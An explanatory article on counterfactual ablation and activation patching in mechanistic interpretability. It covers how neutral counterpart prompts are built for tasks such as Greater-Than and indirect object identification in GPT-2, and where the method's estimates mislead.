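# Counterfactual ablation in mechanistic interpretability: building neutral counterpart inputs, and where the method is hard to apply

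## What counterfactual ablation does

Counterfactual ablation estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to one behaviour. It is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by the computations of its internal parts. A researcher takes a prompt that brings out the behaviour and writes a second, nearly identical prompt that lacks the information the behaviour needs. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces that part's output with its output from the second prompt. If the model's predictions barely change, the part was contributing little. If they change a lot, the part probably matters, although the replacement can also cause a large change by disrupting the rest of the network.

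Li and Janson named the technique counterfactual ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which also contains the fullest critique of it. The practice is several years older, and most researchers know it as a form of activation patching.

### Components, subtasks and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each vector initially encodes only the token and its place in the sequence, and the layers then add to it. Attention heads carry information only from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible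 next token.

Ablation studies usually treat attention heads and MLP blocks as the components. GPT-2 small, which was used in much of the early work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Some studies ablate single neurons or whole layers instead. A component's activation on a prompt x, written A(x), is its output when the model runs on x. In a transformer, this output is one vector per token position.

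A component is important only relative to some behaviour, so the researcher also has to specify one. Li and Janson define a subtask as a distribution of prompts, chosen by people, that isolates one thing the model does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out the subtask. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two standard checks on such a claim. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour, and the circuit alone should reproduce it. Both checks require a way to switch components off.

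### The procedure

Ablating a component means running the model with that component's activation replaced, without changing any weights. Li and Janson write $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ for the model's output on x when component A takes the value a in place of A(x). The model runs normally up to A, then computes everything downstream using a, so the replacement can affect any later component that depends on A's output, directly or indirectly.

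The ablation loss gap, written Δ, measures the damage:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus\mathcal{A}}(X),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here D is the subtask, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus\mathcal{A}}$ is the model with A ablated, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the full model's prediction and Q is the ablated model's, the divergence is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over possible next tokens. It is zero when the two predictions agree, and infinite when Q is zero for any token that has nonzero probability under P.

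Researchers compare the ablated model's output with the full model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Li and Janson justify this with the example of a model that computes a near-optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. An explanation that omits the noise looks complete when scored against the correct answers, but scoring it against the model's actual outputs reveals that part of the computation is missing. Using the full model's prediction also provides a whole probability distribution for comparison on each prompt, whereas a labelled example provides only one correct token. Many studies, however, measure something else, such as accuracy or the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

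Counterfactual ablation fills in the substitute value as follows.

1. Take a prompt x from the subtask and build its counterpart π(x). The rule π is the counterfactual map.
2. Run the model on π(x) and store A(π(x)), one vector for each position.
3. Run the model on x. When the computation reaches A, overwrite the vector at the first position with the stored vector from the first position, the second with the second, and so on to the end.
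4. Let the run finish and compare its prediction with the ordinary prediction on x.
5. Average over many prompts to obtain Δ, and repeat for every component of interest.

In symbols:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\setminus\mathcal{A}}_{\text{CF}}(x) = \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(x,\;\mathcal{A}(\pi(x))\big)$$

Li and Janson ask that π(x) be "neutral", meaning that it should keep most of x and drop only the information the subtask needs. For example, the year in a sentence about a war that began in 1732 might be changed to 1701. The map may also choose replacements, such as names, at random.

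Replacing an activation with one from a second prompt is more targeted than deleting it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations on this prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation worsens the model's output if any of these was important. Copying the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

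Counterfactual ablation is computationally intensive because steps 3 and 4 require a new run for each component. A full sweep of GPT-2 small takes 156 runs per prompt, and a sweep over the neurons of a large model is infeasible. Li and Subramani, among others, therefore use gradient-based approximations that score all components at once.

### Other values to put in

The stored activation is only one candidate for a. Li and Janson compare it with several others:

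| Method | Value that replaces A(x) | Can it depend on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | no |
| Mean ablation | the average of A over the subtask | no |
| Resample ablation | the activation on another prompt, drawn at random from the subtask | no |
| Gaussian-noise ablation | A(x) plus random noise | yes |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)) | yes |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | the average of A over the counterparts | no |

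An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may still depend on it. Counterfactual ablation is partial. The sentence about 1701 still mentions a war and names the eighteenth century, so A(π(x)) can still supply both facts to the rest of the network, and Δ does not measure the component's part in supplying them. This is an advantage when studying only the start year, but it makes Δ an underestimate of everything the component contributes.

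Zero ablation is the crudest of the six. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant offset. They found the results of zero ablation noisy. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation and so keeps whatever is true of every prompt in the subtask, which can include information the model needs for the task. For example, Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. An average over such sentences still encodes that some name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the answer. They therefore used counterfactual mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences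 with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position constant. This makes their version partial by Li and Janson's definition, because the replacement depends on which template x came from.

Researchers often add Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, which gives them a corrupted run without having to write a second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

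The choice among these values can change a study's findings. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when the test used resample ablation, circuits found on one band of inputs helped slightly more on that band than on others, and the difference was significant in every model. With mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

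### Which run receives the foreign value

Counterfactual ablation puts neutral values into the ordinary run. Much of the literature does the reverse and puts clean values into a corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, define activation patching with three runs: one on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), one on a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and one on the corrupted prompt with a single component restored to its clean value. If the third run brings back "Paris", the component carries information needed to produce that answer.

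Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring ordinary activations in the neutral run denoising, and inserting neutral activations into the ordinary run noising. They stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose component C produces the right output only when A and B both supply the right signal. Setting either A or B to its neutral value breaks the ordinary run, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in the neutral run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the other is still neutral, so denoising misses both. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, noising either one alone has no effect, so noising misses both. Restoring either one is enough, so denoising finds them.

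Real models contain something close to this second arrangement. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying a name when the heads that normally do it are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect in one study, so ablating the original component usually still has a measurable effect, though a smaller one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this as a general weakness of counterfactual methods, which systematically miss components when several are each sufficient for an effect. A small Δ from counterfactual ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

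### Deletion and spoofing

A large Δ is also ambiguous, because a replacement can hurt performance in two ways, which Li and Janson distinguish as deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about x that the component was supplying, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of information that does not belong to x. The inserted value may lead the model to treat x as though it were some other input x′. Or it may conflict with what the remaining components carry, so that later activations take values that never occurred in training, and from which the model never learned to make sensible predictions. For example, if one head outputs a plural subject while all the others output a singular one, the network is in a state that no actual sentence would have produced.

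Li and Janson's smallest example shows the difference between deletion and the first form of spoofing. A classifier has two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels, and it relies entirely on component A to tell the inputs apart. It outputs (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. If we remove the information in A, the sensible output is (0.5, 0.5), and the KL loss on x is 1·log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert A(x′) into the run on x, the classifier outputs (0, 1). It then assigns no probability to the label to which the full model gave probability 1, so the loss is log(1/0), which is infinite. A does the same job in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the inserted value.

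This is why the counterpart should be neutral. An answer-flipping input, one whose correct answer differs from that of x, behaves much like x′ in the example. Such pairs are common. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) pair "86 + 15" with "86 + 16", and build similar pairs for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on another task with those neurons set to the values they take on the alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent when they did not. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the larger figure overstates the loss of information, because an activation from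 "86 + 16" favours 102 over 101 instead of leaving the sum open. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain effects is more reliable, because Han and colleagues obtained similar results with mean and zero ablation, which introduce no rival answer.

Keeping most tokens the same mainly addresses the second form of spoofing, the clash with other components. Li and Janson consider this the main reason so many researchers use paired prompts, but they do not think it removes spoofing entirely. Their own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the single constant that gives the smallest Δ.

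### Where the practice came from

Counterfactual ablation descends directly from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of gender bias that borrowed mediation analysis from the statistics of clinical trials. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

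After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one component, they kept the nurse prompt and set the component to the value it takes on the man prompt. The resulting shift is the natural indirect effect, and the run that produces it is $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, \mathcal{A}(\pi(x)))$, where π turns "nurse" into "man". For the natural direct effect, they ran the man prompt with the component held at its nurse value. On a set of sentences where the edit swapped "she" for "he", intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

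"Man" is not a neutral replacement in Li and Janson's sense, because it strongly favours "he". Vig and colleagues also tried "person" and measured the pronoun "they". "Person" is gender-neutral, but it still favours a particular answer.

A second line of work started from hypotheses about algorithms. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, intervened on the internal states of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, named this operation interchange intervention and built a general method on it. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. The test runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at that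 location, and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention performs the same operation as counterfactual ablation, but it tests for one specific predicted output. Any second input will work, because the inserted value is meant to spoof the rest of the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later formally defined the operation, along with a recursive version in which the inserted value may itself come from a run with an intervention.

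Wang and colleagues brought paired prompts into circuit analysis. They averaged activations over sentences with three random names, and they also paired each original sentence with one such counterpart and copied the counterpart's activations into the original run along chosen paths only. This refinement, called path patching, shows whether an attention head affects the output directly or through another head. They used it to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

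In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) adopted path patching and used counterpart inputs with the start year 01. Li and Janson cite this as their example of counterfactual ablation. Hanna and colleagues also used these inputs to test a finished circuit, scoring the model by the probability on valid end years minus the probability on invalid ones. When everything outside the circuit received the 01 version, the model kept 89.5 per cent of its original score. When only the circuit received it, the score fell to −36.6 per cent of the original, meaning that the model favoured invalid years. The negative score suggests that the 01 version did more than delete information. A component that receives it still boosts years later than 01, as Hanna and colleagues note, and most of those years are wrong for a war that began in, say, 1790.

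### Overlapping names

Researchers don't use consistent terms for these methods. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, but several of these also have narrower meanings. Causal tracing can mean any restoring of clean activations, or only the version with Gaussian noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. Resample ablation is the term most likely to confuse anyone comparing results. Li and Janson use it when the second prompt is an independent random draw from the subtask, while Heimersheim and Nanda use it for noising with a chosen corrupted prompt, which makes it nearly a synonym of counterfactual ablation. Mueller uses "patching ablation" for pairs with opposite answers and, in a footnote, for activations from an unrelated input. The prompt x is also called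 the clean, original, base or destination prompt, and π(x) is called the corrupted, source or patch prompt.

Researchers disagree about what "counterfactual" means. Some reserve the word for inputs with a different correct answer. Mueller finds this too narrow and applies it to any activation that the component would not naturally take on x, including those used in zero and mean ablation. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) judge the field's claims by the stricter definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks causal questions on a ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Ablation and patching are on the intervention rung because they support claims about how an edit changes some measure over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out.

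Vig and colleagues had been more hopeful because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without an intervention as often as needed, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Such a comparison establishes what a given replacement does to a given prompt, but not what an untried replacement would do. Δ is also an average over one subtask under one choice of π.

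## Building a neutral prompt step by step

Li and Janson describe the construction of counterparts as a subjective process that takes human ingenuity. Published studies nevertheless go through much the same steps:

1. State the behaviour, and choose a number that measures it on each prompt.
2. Find the tokens that carry the information the behaviour needs.
3. Choose replacements that take this information away, if possible without suggesting a rival answer.
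4. Leave every other token alone.
5. Run the full model on the counterpart, with nothing ablated, and confirm that the behaviour has disappeared.

The first step, choosing a task, limits which behaviours the method can handle. Hanna and colleagues advise choosing a task that the model can do, that has clear right and wrong answers, and that needs only a single next-token prediction. They also prefer a continuous measure to accuracy. If a replacement lowers the probability of the right answer from 90 to 60 per cent, accuracy stays the same because the right answer still ranks first.

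The last step is easy to skip, but an edit that looks sufficient can leave much of the behaviour in place. In the repeated-name sentences of Wang and colleagues, the model should finish with the name that appears only once. One might try to remove the repetition cue by repeating that name too. They did this for a different purpose, to trick the model, by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the wrong one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent on ordinary prompts. Activations from such a sentence would still contain some information about the answer, so Δ would be too small.

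Corrupting a prompt with noise carries the same risk. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can recover the correct completion. In Li and Janson's experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject of the sentence still left the correct answer with an average probability of 12.3 per cent, down from 30.6 per cent.

### Greater-Than: changing one token

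Hanna and colleagues built the Greater-Than subtask from sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit ending above 32. The main measure is the probability on valid endings minus the probability on invalid ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score without using the start year. To check whether the probabilities jump at the start year, Hanna and colleagues therefore also compute $p_{\mathrm{YY}+1}-p_{\mathrm{YY}-1}$, where YY is the ending of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending y.

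Li and Janson print an example pair in slightly different words:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | The | conflict | began | in | 18 | 89 | and | ended | in | 18 |
| π(x) | The | conflict | began | in | 18 | 01 | and | ended | in | 18 |

The two prompts differ only at position 6. Because attention heads only carry information forward, every activation at positions 1 to 5 is the same in both runs, and replacing it changes nothing. Activations differ at position 6 because the tokens differ, and they can also differ at positions 7 to 10, where the tokens match, because heads may have copied the start year forward. The model makes its prediction at position 10. Any effect of the replacement must therefore come from the start year's ending, either at position 6 or at a later position where some component has copied it.

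Using 01 makes the counterpart neutral as well as different. If the replacement were 45, the activations would carry a definite boundary, "later than 45", which is wrong for a conflict that began in 1889. The boundary set by 01 allows every ending from 02 to 99, including all ten that are right for 1889. The ending 00 would be lower still, but GPT-2 encodes years such as 1800 as a single token, so the two prompts would no longer align token by token.

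If the counterpart were fully neutral, the model would spread its probability evenly over the 98 endings from 02 to 99. These predictions would score (10 − 88)/98, or about −0.80, against a start year of 89, because ten endings would count as right and 88 as wrong. The same predictions would score about +0.80 against a start year of 11. The average score over all start years from 02 to 98 would be exactly zero, as it should be for a model with no information about the start year.

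The 01 counterpart is neutral about which endings are permissible, but GPT-2 small still gives some of them much more probability than others. Hanna and colleagues found that it gives more probability to the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because the wars and pilgrimages in its training data seldom lasted longer. After a start year of 01, the same tendency would raise the probability of endings up to about 20, which are too early for most prompts in the dataset. This may partly explain why the score became negative, rather than falling to zero, when they gave the circuit 01 inputs.

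Replacing the year's ending with 01 also changes how strongly attention heads read the start year, as well as which year they read. Hanna and colleagues noticed that attention to the start year is rather weak when it ends in 01. An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors to set how strongly it reads each earlier position, and it copies value vectors from those positions. In the team's circuit, giving 01 inputs to the queries and keys alone reduced performance by about 15 per cent, while giving them to the values disrupted it entirely.

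Later studies used the map unchanged. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used it to compare two ways of finding circuits. They kept only the prompts that GPT-2 small completed with a valid year.

### Indirect object identification: changing the names

Wang and colleagues study indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. One of Li and Janson's examples begins "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store" and ends "Alice gave the bone to", so the right answer is Bob. Wang and colleagues measure this behaviour by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the repeated one. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56.

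Three tokens carry the needed information: the two names in the first sentence and the name that opens the second. They tell the model two separate things, namely which names are available and which of them is repeated. Researchers have used at least three maps, and these differ in which of the two they remove. Applied to the same sentence, they give:

| Map | The three names, in order | Are the original names gone? | Is the repetition gone? | Right answer |
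|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | Alice, Bob, Alice | no | no | Bob |
| Three unrelated names | Charlie, David, Emma | yes | yes | none |
| New names, one still repeated | Charlie, David, Charlie | yes | no | David |
| New name in the last position only | Alice, Bob, Charlie | no | yes | none |

With the three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used, Emma could be giving the bone to either of the other two people.

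Li and Janson's example replaces Alice with Charlie both times and Bob with David. They attribute their map to Wang and colleagues and describe it as using "random distinct names". That phrase could describe a prompt with or without a repeated name, but their example keeps the repetition, so it still has a definite right answer, David.

The difference matters because GPT-2 small relies heavily on where the repetition occurs. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, one group of heads detects that a name has appeared before and passes on its position. A second group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and passes on both the name's identity and its position. A third group then copies the remaining name into the prediction.

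Wang and colleagues separated the two by giving the S-inhibition heads activations from specially built sentences. When the sentences had new names in the same pattern, as in Li and Janson's printed pair, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the sentences kept the repeated name but reversed the order of the two names in the first clause, so that the position signal pointed to the wrong name, it fell to −0.99. Across all six combinations they tested, the result was close to

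$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the rival name. The position signal therefore counts more than twice as much as the name's identity, and Li and Janson's printed counterpart does not change that signal.

This is even clearer in the heads that detect the repetition. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with ones from sentences with a different repeated name at the same positions, the logit difference changed by less than 8 per cent of the drop they had obtained from the S-inhibition heads. Activations with an altered position signal produced at least 88 per cent of that drop. A researcher who used only the printed map could easily conclude that these heads play no part in the task. If Li and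 Janson ran the map as printed, their Δ values for counterfactual ablation on IOI largely omit the detection of the repeated name.

The last map in the table comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. *MIB* calls it "ABC", the label Wang and colleagues gave to sentences with three new names, but this map changes only the final name. Both candidates stay in the prompt, and only the cue for choosing between them disappears. This is probably the most neutral of the three maps, because it introduces no new candidate for the answer. It also has the narrowest scope, since a component that only records that Alice and Bob are the available names can do this in both runs and will appear unimportant.

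Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar list of edits for IOI and match each to the property it traces. They recommend narrow edits while searching for a circuit, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use. By that advice, a study of IOI would start by changing single names and finish with prompts that use three unrelated names.

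### Neutral and answer-flipping counterparts

A neutral counterpart tests how much the prediction worsens when a component no longer supplies the needed information, while an answer-flipping counterpart tests more specifically whether the component carries the signal that selects one answer over another. If inserting the component's activation from the answer-flipping counterpart changes the prediction from Bob to Alice, the component carries that signal, and the researcher also learns which way it pushes the prediction.

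The size of the effect means something different in each case. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the two people exchange roles, so that the giver becomes the recipient. Setting the S-inhibition heads to their values on these sentences moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. This is a drop of 6.7, whereas a complete loss of the information would have lowered the logit difference by only about 3.6, to roughly zero.

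Hanna and colleagues nonetheless recommend answer-flipping pairs for applying the approach to other problems. The two prompts should belong to the same sort of task, have the same length, differ in only one or two tokens, and have distinct correct answers. Their example pairs "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". A natural measure is then the probability of "France" minus the probability of "Italy", which responds to small shifts in either direction. Their own 01 inputs only loosely meet the requirement for distinct answers, since every ending that is right for 1889 is also right for 1801.

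The third condition keeps the same circuit active in both runs. Hanna and colleagues consider "Paris is in" a poor counterpart because it doesn't make clear which fact the model should retrieve. However, as with any counterpart that keeps most of the prompt, patching misses components that do the same job in both runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" doesn't find components that detect a political leader or mark the answer as a country.

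Some subtasks have almost no neutral counterpart. Any two numbers have a definite sum, so every change to an addition problem either keeps the answer or introduces a new one. Subject–verb agreement is slightly easier. Changing "the keys" to "the key" flips the verb from "are" to "is", while changing it to "the sheep" allows either verb because "sheep" has the same singular and plural form. But few nouns work this way, and swapping "keys" for "sheep" changes the meaning of the sentence as well as the number of its subject.

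### Fixed maps, random maps and averages

The 01 map gives each prompt one fixed counterpart, so repeating the experiment gives the same Δ. But any peculiarity of the token 01, such as the weak attention it receives, affects every pair. The IOI maps are random because the researcher draws the new names from a list. Any single name may have peculiarities too, but they tend to average out. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs.

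A random map can also be drawn once and then kept fixed. Mueller and colleagues store the randomly chosen names with each prompt in their benchmark, so that everyone tests on identical pairs. They consider this essential because the counterpart largely defines the task. For instance, if the map replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than just producing the right name.

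Researchers can average over a random map in two ways. Counterfactual ablation runs the model once for each draw and averages the losses. Counterfactual mean ablation averages the activations first and inserts the result:

$$\Delta_{\text{CF-mean}}=\mathbb{E}_{X}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,\bar a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big),\qquad \bar a=\mathbb{E}_{X',\pi}\,\mathcal{A}(\pi(X'))$$

Here X′ is another prompt from the subtask. The two results generally differ, because the rest of the network is not linear.

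Averaging the loss over random answer-flipping counterparts doesn't make the ablation neutral, even though each draw points to a different wrong answer. Suppose one component alone determines which of ten sums the model outputs, and the full model gives the right sum a probability of 1. Replacing the component's activation with one from a problem with another sum might leave the right answer with a probability of 0.01, for a loss of log 100, or about 4.6. The next draw makes a different wrong sum likely, but the loss is still 4.6, so the average is also 4.6. A model that only lacked the information would give each sum a probability of 0.1, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.3.

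Averaging the activations can bring the model closer to having no information about the answer, because no single wrong answer stands out in the mean. But the mean may be a vector the component never produces on any prompt. One argument Mueller and colleagues give for real counterparts is that using them only sets a component to values it would actually take.

Li and Janson ran both versions on IOI in GPT-2 small. The average Δ across attention heads and MLP blocks was 0.030 for counterfactual ablation and 0.041 for counterfactual mean ablation, so averaging the activations did more damage on this task. This may be partly because they averaged across templates, whereas Wang and colleagues had averaged within each one. The same token position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

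### Maps for other subtasks

The same procedure has produced maps for a range of other tasks. In each of these examples the counterpart has a new correct answer:

| Subtask | Original prompt | Counterpart | What changes | Right answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | The sum of 42 and 29 is: | both numbers | 91 → 71 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Addition, carrying | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | The sum of 21 and 60 is: | whether the ones digits carry | 91 → 81 | Mueller and colleagues |
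| Multiple choice | options labelled A, B, C, D | the same options labelled E, Z, F, L | the letter that stands for the answer | D → L, if the last option is right | Mueller and colleagues |
| Recall of a capital | Paris is the capital of | Rome is the capital of | the city | France → Italy | Hanna and colleagues |
| Choice of attribute | The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | which fact the prompt calls for | Rome → Italy | Heimersheim and Nanda |

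The two addition rows start from the same prompt. Replacing the operands with random numbers changes everything that depends on them. The carrying map targets one step of the calculation, but it also changes both ones digits and the sum, so a component that responds to it may have nothing to do with carrying. Mueller and colleagues mainly use the random version in their experiments.

For some tasks, there are several reasonable ways to map a prompt to a neutral counterpart and no obvious way to choose among them. Haklay and colleagues studied sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions, such as a doctor and a nurse, and the right answer may fit or contradict a gender stereotype. A researcher could change the pronoun, the professions or both, but they expected each option to isolate only part of the mechanism, tied to one kind of bias. They therefore used mean ablation instead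 of paired prompts, averaging over 16 examples that covered all the combinations of pronoun and stereotype.

For closing brackets, the model's own behaviour determines which counterparts are usable. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models complete short lines of code such as "print(str(691", which needs two closing parentheses. To build a counterpart, they replaced one opening parenthesis with a double one, so that the line needs one more at the end. They varied which parenthesis they replaced and sometimes changed the number as well, to get several candidates for each prompt.

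Rai and colleagues then kept only the candidates on which the model gave a higher logit to the counterpart's target token than to the original one. They also kept only the original prompts that the model completed correctly. Together, the two filters ensure that the model responds to the extra parenthesis. Without them, an edit could change the correct answer without changing the model's answer, which would make the pair of little use.

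To score each attention head, they inserted its activation from the counterpart into the original run and computed

$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r')-P_{\text{clean}}(r')}{P_{\text{clean}}(r')}+\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(r)-P_{\text{patched}}(r)}{P_{\text{patched}}(r)}\right]$$

where r is the right token for the original prompt and r′ the right token for the counterpart. The first term rewards a rise in the rival answer, and the second a fall in the original one. Because both are relative changes, a rival that rises from 1 to 5 per cent contributes as much as an original answer that collapses from 90 to 18 per cent. A head can therefore score highly by slightly promoting the rival answer while the right one loses little.

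For some combinations of model and task, no candidate passed the filter, so Rai and colleagues relaxed it to still have a comparison. Their accuracy figures suggest why. GPT-2 XL, for example, always closed two parentheses correctly but never three. Adding a third opening parenthesis to a prompt that needs two closing ones will therefore probably leave its answer at two. The head activations from that run would then support the original answer, and inserting them would have little effect even if the heads were essential to the task.

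## Keeping the two prompts aligned token by token

Most counterparts in published studies have the same number of tokens as the original prompt and differ from it at only a few positions. Li and Janson call this property token parallelism and argue that counterfactual ablation on text relies heavily on it. This is because the method replaces activations position by position, regardless of the words at each position.

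### What a mismatched position inserts

A component's activation at a given position usually reflects the token there and some of the tokens just before it. GPT-2 small, for example, has previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. Suppose a researcher ablates one of these heads on the IOI prompt that begins "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone". If the counterpart changes only the names, the head's output at the first "bone" stays almost the same, because "a" precedes "bone" in both prompts. If the counterpart is an unrelated sentence, the token at that position might be "David", with "and" before it. The head's output then indicates that the previous word was "and", while other components at the same position still carry "bone" and traces of "a", a combination that no real sentence would have produced.

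This is spoofing through conflicting information. It raises Δ even though the word before "bone" doesn't affect whether the answer is Alice or Bob. Li and Janson expect a much higher loss whenever the two prompts differ at many positions, even if most of those positions are irrelevant to the behaviour.

Parallelism also makes Δ easier to interpret. If the prompts differ at only one position, any change in the prediction must come from the token there, but if they differ at ten, Δ mixes the effect of the token under study with the effects of nine others. The method therefore works best on behaviours where one or a few tokens carry the relevant information.

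### Random resampling on two tasks

Li and Janson support their claim with a comparison that uses resample ablation, which draws the second prompt at random from the subtask. How well two random prompts line up depends on the dataset. Greater-Than has a single template, so "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" might be paired with "The deal began in 1547 and ended in 15", which differs only in the noun and the digits of the years.

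The IOI prompts come from 15 templates that differ in structure and length. The sentence about Alice, Bob and the bone might be paired at random with "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument, and Charlie said to". Li and Janson put padding tokens in front of the shorter sentence to make the lengths equal. Even so, these two prompts have the same token at only one position, the final "to". When the randomly drawn prompt is the longer one, they use its activations only up to the length of the original, so the final position, where the model makes its prediction, receives an activation from the middle of another sentence.

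The cost of this misalignment is clearest when most of the model receives replacement values. For each task and each type of ablation, Li and Janson searched for a small circuit and ablated everything outside it. The IOI circuits kept 400 to 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, and the Greater-Than circuits kept 200 to 300. For comparison, they also tested random circuits of the same size:

| Task | Ablation outside the circuit | Δ, optimized circuit | Δ, random circuits |
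|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | resample | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Greater-Than | counterfactual | 0.021 | 1.785 |
| IOI | resample | 1.779 | 6.527 |
| IOI | counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 |

If the full model were certain of one answer, a loss of 0.056 would mean that the ablated model still gave that answer a probability of about 95 per cent, and a loss of 1.779 would mean a probability of about 17 per cent. Switching from counterfactual to resample ablation multiplies the loss of the optimized circuit by 2.7 on Greater-Than and by 9.3 on IOI.

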